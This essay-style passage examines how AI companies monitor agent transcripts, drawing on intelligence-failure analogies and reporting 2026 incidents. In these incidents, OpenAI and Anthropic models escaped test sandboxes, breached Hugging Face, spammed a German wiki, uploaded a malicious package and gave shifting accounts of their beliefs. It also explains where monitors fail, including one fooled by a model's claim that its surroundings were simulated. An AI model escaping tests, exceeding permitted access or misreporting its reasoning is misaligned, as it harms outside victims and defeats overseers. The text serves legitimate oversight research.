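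On Flight 253, the Intelligence Community Review Panel accepted much of Leiter's argument. It cited Wohlstetter and objected to the phrase "connect the dots", which it thought trivialised the work of people dealing with thousands of messages a day. But it concluded that analysts could have found the connections. Searching for "Umar Farouk" together with "Nigeria" would have cut the reports to a manageable number, and an analyst with the father's warning had reason to try it. The panel was less sure that officials would then have banned the son from flying under the standards of the time.

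Betts's point about remedies also proved right. Nominations to the watchlist rose sharply after the attack, and warnings became so common that the panel feared the agencies were creating more noise for themselves.

### The Hugging Face breach and the German wiki

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve test tasks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which starts with an action on 9 July 2026. The agents entered the company's live systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access two days later. To make sense of the 17,613 actions it recovered, the company grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

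Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

OpenAI had the opposite problem: it had records of the agents' activity but did not know what they meant. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the sequence of events. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company, apparently to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered an attack on an internal system that stores software packages, and linked it to agents gaining unauthorised access in its security tests. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords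 and keys found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

The credentials connected the two halves. If OpenAI had kept a searchable list of the outside systems its test agents contacted, it could have searched it for Hugging Face on 16 July and probably found the answer that day.

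Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. It is hard to excuse the delay by saying the danger was clear only in hindsight, because an agent leaving a sealed test deserves an immediate investigation even if nobody can foresee a particular attack.

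The German wiki is a better example of harm that is hard to see in any one run. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site from mid-May, a slightly lower figure than the 17,000 posts reported elsewhere. A monitor that scored each run separately could correctly rate thousands of them as trivial, because one agent posting one note on an obscure website looks like a minor oddity. Counting edits by site would have made the pattern obvious.

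OpenAI did not publicise the wiki incident at first because the company considered it similar to misbehaviour it had already described. It said it had historically treated misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, as a research question to report in publications. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of recognising it. An agent's misuse of the internet can fall between these two categories, much as the September 2001 plot fell between foreign and domestic threats. Researchers may record the misuse as an interesting finding, and the security team may never hear of it.

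### How to link runs

A company has to link runs that look harmless, as well as group the flags its monitor has raised. In the wiki case, grouping flags would not have been enough, because a monitor might never have flagged any of the individual edits.

Software can connect separate warnings by extracting identifiers from every transcript as it arrives. Useful identifiers include the account that started the run, the outside systems the agent contacted, the credentials it used and the files it created or read. The software stores them in an index, with credentials scrambled so that the index does not become a list of passwords. When a new run contains an identifier, the index returns every earlier run that contained it. A second program then scores these runs as a group, and a reviewer sees one case with a summary of all of them.

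A group can be much more suspicious than any of its members. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that something is wrong:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a group is harmful by L, the number of times more likely that evidence is if the group is harmful than if it is harmless. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 100,000, and each of the group's ten runs contains a mildly odd action that is three times as likely in a harmful group as in a harmless one. One such action raises the odds to 3 to 100,000. All ten together raise them to 59,049 to 100,000, which is a 37 per cent chance that the group is harmful.

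This works only if the ten actions are independent. If all ten agents did the same odd thing because a user gave them the same odd instruction, the ten actions provide about as much evidence as one, and the odds stay near 3 to 100,000. The program should therefore discount features that the runs share for an obvious reason, such as a common template.

Some identifiers are also far more informative than others. If 10,000 runs use a popular code repository, it links nearly 50 million pairs of runs and reveals almost nothing. The NSA's leads had the same weakness when a suspect used a shop's telephone, which connected him to all the other customers. Two runs that both edit a dormant German wiki are much more likely to be related. A company can reduce the problem by giving each link less weight the more runs share the identifier.

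Links are also easy to miss when one person goes by several names. In 2001 the CIA had reports about a plotter known only as Mukhtar, and separate reports that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the September attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On 28 August a cable reported that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected it with the earlier reports. An index would need to treat the two names as one from then on and search its old records again. The same problem arises when an AI agent uses several accounts or addresses.

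### What linking costs

The number of possible false matches grows much faster than the number of runs. A company with 1,000,000 runs a week has about 500 billion pairs of runs to compare. If one unrelated pair in a billion appears to match by chance, the company gets 500 false links a week. Comparing each week's runs with those of the previous 52 weeks adds 52 trillion pairs and 52,000 false links every week.

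A team that reads fifty transcripts a week could not check these links. Each link should therefore change the score of an existing case instead of creating a new case, and a match with an old run should need stronger evidence than a match with a recent one.

Linking separate warnings also gives an organisation a reason to keep data longer. *New Counterterrorism Guidelines Allow U.S. to Hold Americans’ Data Longer* (Khan, 2012) reported that in March 2012 the US government allowed the National Counterterrorism Center to hold Americans' data for longer. The Center's *NCTC Mission Justification* attributes the change partly to the government's limited ability to search several agencies' records before Fort Hood and Flight 253. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said analysts needed to be able to search the data for up to five years.

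Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog, objected that the government had plenty of opportunity to stop Abdulmutallab because his father had warned it. The dates support this objection. According to the White House, agencies gathered most of the relevant intelligence between mid-October and late December 2009, so they would still have had that intelligence under a three-month retention limit. The case shows a need for better searching, but it is poor evidence for keeping everybody's records for five years.

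Thirty days is probably too short a time to keep agent transcripts, since under that limit OpenAI would have lost the earliest signs of the Hugging Face breach by July. A company could delete the full transcripts and keep the index of identifiers as a smaller record.

### From detection to notice

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, ten days after the first known action and six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents. It told Hugging Face the same day it understood the connection and told the public the next day, so almost all the delay came before detection.

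Other cases took much longer to detect or report. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but it could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

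Victims often notice the harm before the AI company does. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security test, the repository removed it within an hour, but Anthropic did not know about the upload until it searched its transcripts in July. AI companies should therefore give outside organisations an easy way to report suspicious activity and ask whether an agent was responsible.

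Early notice also helps the company that gives it. OpenAI solved its own case only after speaking to Hugging Face. But an early account is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic publicly described three break-ins within a week of finding them, but it overlooked a fourth and put too much trust in what its models had said about their beliefs. It could have limited the second mistake by reporting only what the models had done and leaving the explanation for later.

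### Blocking compared with later review

In August 2001 the FBI debated whether to arrest Moussaoui immediately or watch him to learn more. The case agent decided that preventing him from getting more flight training mattered most. The arrest stopped him, but investigators lost the chance to see whom he would contact. A company faces a much easier choice with an AI agent, because it can block the dangerous action, stop the run, and then restart the model from the same point in a simulated environment to see what it would have done.

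| | Blocking monitor | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Acts before the harm | Acts after the harm, sometimes by months |
| Cost of a false alarm | Interrupts or ends legitimate work | Takes up a reviewer's time |
| Evidence available | The run so far | The whole run, its results and related runs |

In Anthropic's break-ins, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a review held after the run finished could have come more than a day too late. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. It reached the real internet at about the 30th and published the malicious package at about the 1,400th. A monitor that ended any supposedly sealed test as soon as the model reached the internet would have stopped Mythos 5 after less than 2 per cent of those actions.

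False alarms are a serious problem in runs this long. In Anthropic's early test of auto mode, the automated check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a harmless run of 1,881 actions would be wrongly blocked seven or eight times on average. That may be tolerable if the agent can try another method after a block. If each block ended the run, its chance of finishing would be below one in 1,000. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the monitor would have to wrongly block no more than about one action in 37,000.

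Rules that end a run must therefore be narrow. Internet access in a sealed test is a good trigger because hardly any harmless run should set it off. Vaguer signs, such as strange reasoning, are better left to a reviewer who can later compare them with the rest of the run and with related runs.

A blocking monitor can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that the checks in auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents it examined closely, while the cyberattack filters used on one of its public models would have stopped all three. The company had run its tests without those filters, as is usual in security testing.

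### Replaying a run

Being able to rerun an agent matters because a single run can be misleading. In one of the break-ins, an Anthropic research model identified its target as real and stopped. But when researchers replayed the run, the model continued the attack in most repetitions.

Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 run with changed evidence show that what the model said was only weakly connected to what it did. Adding signs that the internet was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, raised the share of replays in which it said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it kept acting outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. When the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never tried to upload the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent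 of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came right before its next turn, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. One instruction at the start of a long task is therefore a weak safeguard, and ending the run is more reliable than telling the model to use only the allowed systems.

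Replays have their own weaknesses. They start in the middle of a run, when the model has already been misbehaving, and another Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems, sometimes unrealistically. The model may also notice that a replay is artificial. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a full simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot establish what they would do in a real one.

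### Questioning the model

Researchers can also pause a transcript and ask the model what it thinks it is doing. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it answered yes up to 88 per cent of the time. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.

Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers under ordinary questioning and 27 per cent when researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent.

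These answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. That does not prove it was lying, because the earlier part of the run may have biased its judgement. Researchers showed individual outputs from the run, without context, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. The model was therefore able to tell the difference, but it had mostly stopped doing so during the run, when it clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

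Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was less sure than it sounded, but the tools can produce plausible descriptions of things that are not there.

An agent's explanation is most useful as a lead to investigate. If an agent says it deleted only its own files, somebody can check the system's records. If it says it thought a target was fictional, researchers can replay the run with proof that the target is real.

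## Testing what a monitoring system misses

In March 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Two months earlier, an early version of the same model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a security test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. METR was referring to public use, so its statement may well have been accurate. But how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how likely somebody was to notice one.

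### Why a quiet monitor is hard to interpret

If a monitor finds nothing, either the agents did nothing harmful or the monitor missed what they did. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its agents produce no harmful transcripts and that they produce ten a week. If they do produce ten a week, and the whole system, from recording to human review, finds 30 per cent of harmful transcripts, it would miss all ten in about 3 per cent of weeks. After one week with no findings, the company could reasonably lower its estimate of the chance that it has a problem from 50 to about 3 per cent.

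If the system finds only 1 per cent of harmful transcripts, it would miss all ten in 90 per cent of weeks, and a week without flags would lower the chance that harmful transcripts were present only to about 47 per cent. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms, they could not flag anything, so eleven months without flags were no evidence that harmful transcripts were absent.

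Reviewers cannot tell from flags alone how many harmful transcripts the system missed. If they examine all fifty flags from a week and find that five are real, they know that the precision was 10 per cent, but not whether the agents produced five harmful transcripts that week or five hundred.

To estimate recall, a company needs harmful cases that it did not get from the monitor. It can construct them, search for them among unflagged transcripts, or hear about them from somebody else.

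### Synthetic attacks

The most direct method is to construct harmful transcripts and run the monitor on them. If a monitor flags 360 of 400 synthetic attacks, its estimated recall is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

That margin accounts for chance in sampling the attacks, but not for the testers' choice of which kinds to include. Suppose a monitor catches 98 per cent of blunt attacks and 40 per cent of subtle ones. Its measured recall will be about 92 per cent if nine-tenths of the test attacks are blunt, 69 per cent if the two kinds are equally common, and about 46 per cent if nine-tenths are subtle. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) measured how the miss rate of a monitor that OpenAI had previously run varied with the attacks chosen.

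Nobody knows what a misaligned model would try, so nobody knows which mixture of attacks a test should include. A company should therefore report recall separately for each broad kind of attack and worry most about the lowest figure. An agent trying to avoid detection would choose attacks that seemed likely to work, and these would probably resemble the ones the monitor is worst at catching.

The company also has to hide some of the test attacks from the engineers who improve the monitor. Otherwise the engineers will fix the particular misses they have seen, and measured recall will rise faster than actual recall.

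### What covert tests showed at US airports

A monitor can pass these tests while the system around it fails. For example, the fake images that airports plant in X-ray scans test whether a screener recognises a threat on a screen, but they do not test the metal detector, the search that follows an alarm or the procedures at the checkpoint.

In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tested airport checkpoints as a whole by posing as passengers and trying to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through them. In June, ABC News reported that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. If those attempts were typical, the true detection rate was probably between 1 and 12 per cent.

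In one test, an investigator with a fake bomb taped to his back set off an alarm, but the screeners who searched him by hand did not find the bomb. A test of the detector alone would have counted this as a success because the alarm went off. Similarly, a test of an AI monitor counts a flag as a success even if a reviewer later dismisses it.

On the day of the ABC report, the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, reassigned the acting head of the screening agency. That November the department's inspector general, John Roth, whose office had run the tests, told Congress that the failures involved equipment, procedures and human error. Two years later ABC News reported that screeners were still missing roughly 80 per cent of test items, so exposing the problem had not quickly fixed it.

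Seventy tests were enough to show that screening was bad. To show that a system is good, a company would need a similar number of tests with almost no misses. To be 95 per cent confident that the system catches at least 95 per cent of a given kind of attack, it would need 59 tests in a row without a miss.

An AI company can run the same kind of test by inserting synthetic attacks into its normal flow of transcripts without telling the reviewers. A few people outside the review team should know which cases are fake, so they can stop the company from shutting down real work over a fake attack. They should also record what happened to every attack at each stage, because a single pass or fail would not show what to fix.

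### From a flag to a finding

Small losses at several stages add up quickly. The table shows what happens to 1,000 synthetic attacks at each stage of a hypothetical system whose monitor flags 95 per cent of the attacks it reads.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 760 |
| The second filter keeps the flag | 50% | 380 |
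| The flag ranks high enough for a person to read | 40% | 152 |
| The reviewer judges it harmful | 70% | 106 |

The company could truthfully advertise a 95 per cent detection rate, although its staff would recognise only about 11 per cent of the attacks. A perfect monitor would raise the number they recognise from 106 to 112. If reviewers instead read twice as many of the flags left after filtering, it would rise to about 213.

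GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring from what the companies publish. Anthropic publishes the equivalent of the 95 per cent in the table, but not the equivalent of the 152 attacks that reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

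GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that their systems send to human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that companies ensure synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real model might make.

In the table, the first three figures would be 80, 19 and 70 per cent (152 is 19 per cent of the 800 attacks that the monitor reads). Multiplying them gives 11 per cent, which is the figure that matters. The recommendations are easy to adopt because a company would need to publish only a few numbers for each type of deployment and no details of how its monitor works.

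The fifth recommendation is harder to check from outside the company. A company could satisfy the others with easy attacks, and readers would be unable to tell. The third is also of little use if reviewers know they are looking at a test. Whether an attack reaches a person depends on how many other flags arrive that week, so the company has to run the test during normal work.

Anthropic gave its sampling rates in its August risk report, and OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic falls outside its monitoring, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, according to Srikumar and Nguyen's article in Tech Policy Press, but a roadmap sets out plans rather than test results.

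### Auditing unflagged cases

Synthetic attacks can reveal only the kinds of misses that somebody thought to test. An audit of randomly chosen unflagged transcripts can also reveal harm that nobody imagined, if it is common enough to appear in the sample.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of these transcripts and find nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule of thumb, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts is harmful. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent.

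That can still mean hundreds of missed cases. If the company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week and the monitor flags 10,000, up to 990 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts could be harmful. If the monitor correctly flagged nine harmful transcripts, its recall could be anywhere from just under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. To show that recall was at least 50 per cent, the reviewers would have to read about 330,000 unflagged transcripts and find no harm.

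The same audit works well for common misconduct. Suppose 20,000 transcripts a week contain it, and the monitor correctly flags 18,000 of those and wrongly flags 9,800 others. The 2,000 misses are about 0.2 per cent of the unflagged transcripts, so auditing 3,000 unflagged transcripts would find about six. If the company knew how many flags were correct, it could conclude that the monitor's recall was between about 81 and 96 per cent. For agents that skip checks or misreport their work, this audit is probably a better test of the monitor than synthetic attacks, because the cases are real.

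Auditing 3,000 transcripts at fifty a week would take people more than a year. An AI model could do it much faster, but the limit assumes that the reader recognises every harmful transcript. If the model recognises only half, the true limit is about 1 in 500. If it makes the same mistakes as the monitor, the audit may find nothing, however much the monitor has missed. People should therefore read at least part of the sample.

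A company can get more from the same effort by auditing its most sensitive work separately. If 100,000 transcripts a week come from agents with access to important systems, an audit of 3,000 of them that finds none harmful puts an upper bound of about 100 a week on the harmful ones in that group. That is far below 990, but it could still leave a lot of sabotage undetected.

### Comparing the monitor with other sources

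In the third method, the company takes cases it learned about in other ways, such as from an outside organisation's complaint or an engineer who noticed a missing file, and checks how many the monitor had also flagged.

Suppose the monitor has found 40 real cases and staff have separately reported 20, of which the monitor also found 16. Its estimated recall is therefore 80 per cent. If its 40 cases are 80 per cent of the total, there are about 50. The monitor and staff found 44 different cases between them, so both missed about six. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from the number of animals they catch twice.

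The estimate is right only if the cases that staff notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. Suppose instead that, of 100 harmful cases, twenty are obvious and eighty are subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and twenty of the subtle ones, so its recall is 40 per cent. Staff report ten cases, all obvious, and the monitor flagged all ten, so the company estimates its recall at 100 per cent. GovAI sees this weakness in OpenAI's comparison with employee reports.

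The best sources for finding what a monitor misses detect different things than the monitor does. A network log records a connection whether or not an agent's reasoning sounds suspicious. Outside victims are useful for the same reason. Hugging Face, for instance, detected the attack by OpenAI's agents through its own systems. But victims tend to report only harm they can see.

The comparison works only if the company records whether the monitor had flagged each case before the outside report arrived. The FBI lacked this kind of record for the NSA's leads until it made field offices report what came of them. Reviewers also have to count the cases where the monitor failed, which is easy to forget once somebody has fixed the problem.

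### Replaying monitors on the 2026 incidents

The break-ins that Anthropic found in 2026 gave it transcripts of its models doing actual harm, which are rarer than synthetic attacks. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely to see which monitors would have caught them.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
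| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed it | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack; would have caught it | 55% |
| A research model breaks into outside systems | Would have caught it | 7% |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statements that its surroundings were simulated, and so classified the actions as permissible. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, which still contained the evidence of harm, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions instead of 1 per cent.

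A flag rate of 1 per cent would produce about nineteen flags in a run of 1,881 actions. These would hardly have stood out, because Anthropic's monitors had earlier flagged roughly 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic.

The research model's case suggests that monitors should not ignore an agent's reasoning. The offline monitor would probably have failed if the model had not noticed the harm it was causing and said so, because the actions alone did not clearly show it. Consistent with this, auto mode, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked most of what Mythos 5 did but very little of what the research model did. Anthropic also thought the research model's run looked unusually like a normal security exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

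A company could run the offline monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and flag any transcript that either version flags. This would take more computing and produce more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, the two together wrongly flag up to 2 per cent. That seems worthwhile for high-risk work, since the two versions evidently fail on different cases.

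Some successes in the replay are less impressive than they look. The filters that stop customers of Claude Fable 5 from mounting cyberattacks would have stopped all three runs, and they flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each. But they also reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise, so they would have stopped a well-behaved model at the same point. Anthropic therefore does not use them in security tests. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents with such behaviour in mind.

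Three incidents are also far too few to measure recall. Catching two out of three is consistent with a true recall of about 9 to 99 per cent. All three came from the same partner's exercises, and Anthropic had not yet replayed the fourth incident.

The replay was more useful for exposing a kind of failure Anthropic hadn't tested for. Before the break-ins, the company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such exercises to its testing of new models, and it is running an extra monitor, instructed to look for incidents like these, on internal work. A company that turns every real miss into several new tests with varied details will slowly make its synthetic attacks more realistic.

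### Testing and review by outsiders

People who design a monitor have trouble imagining what it will miss, so Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders test theirs. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises of about three weeks each. In one, a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In the other, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This shows that the companies' own tests had left gaps that one or two people could find in a few weeks, though it does not give a recall figure for either system.

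Outside reviewers can also check a company's claims about its monitoring. The PCLOB checked claims about the NSA's telephone programme, with advantages that no reviewer of an AI company has. Congress had made it an independent agency with five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. It saw classified documents and, according to Medine, received full cooperation from the intelligence agencies. Officials reviewed its report for classified information before publication, but the resulting changes did not affect its analysis.

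The main weakness of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was that it arrived late. The 9/11 Commission had recommended such a board in 2004, but the PCLOB did not have all five members until May 2013, days before the first stories based on Snowden's documents. By then the NSA had been collecting telephone records in bulk for more than eleven years. Only after the leak did thirteen senators ask the board to investigate. The board also had no power to order the changes it recommended.

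METR's access depends on agreements with the companies, and the terms have varied a lot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed employees. They also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised formal concerns. They agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was.

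An earlier version of that review listed seventeen minor and six significant problems, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. This is a benefit of reviewing a draft, but it also means readers saw a better argument than the one the company was first satisfied with.

In May 2026, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Because METR has been willing to disagree in public, its agreement on other occasions is more informative.

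Some later reviews had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither. Reviewers who have only a report can check its reasoning but not whether the monitors are running. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for an earlier trial found that its monitoring left out some kinds of agent traffic.

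In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them now work in its offices, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026). A separate agreement, for an initial eight weeks, covers METR's investigation of the break-ins. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters.

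The first large assessment under the October terms showed how much the right to redact can matter, although it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not monitoring. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it for themselves.

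Unlike the PCLOB's independence, which came from law, METR's comes from an agreement that Anthropic chose to make. A company under pressure could offer worse terms next time or pick a friendlier reviewer. One internal check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board. The trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web.

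### What to publish and what to withhold

The best reason to publish test results is that a company's staff have an interest in believing its monitoring works. Outsiders who can see how many attacks get through at each stage can challenge weak tests, compare companies and notice when the figures get worse. Other companies can also learn from the failures. Any developer whose monitor reads an agent's reasoning now has reason to check whether it would have made the same mistake about Mythos 5.

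*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong for monitoring, because a precise description of what a monitor misses also explains how to get past it, and future models may read that description in their training data. The second is a much weaker reason to hide test results, because a competitor gains little from learning how often Anthropic's reviewers recognise an attack.

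Publishing even a detection rate alone carries some risk. If a company announced that it caught only 11 per cent of synthetic attacks, a malicious employee, or a model that had read the figure, might decide that sabotage was worth trying. A company that published an honest but low figure would also look worse than one that published nothing or tested itself on easy attacks. This is an argument for requiring every company to report the same measures.

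A reasonable compromise is to publish GovAI's four measures for a few broad kinds of attack, along with the number of tests and who designed them, but to delay any figure that exposes a serious weakness until the company has fixed it. The transcripts, the monitor's instructions and the attacks that worked would go only to outside reviewers. Those reviewers could also check whether the company has good reasons for withholding information. METR did this in its 2025 review, where it examined each of Anthropic's redactions, judged whether the stated reason was fair, and told readers which redactions affected its view of the company's claims.
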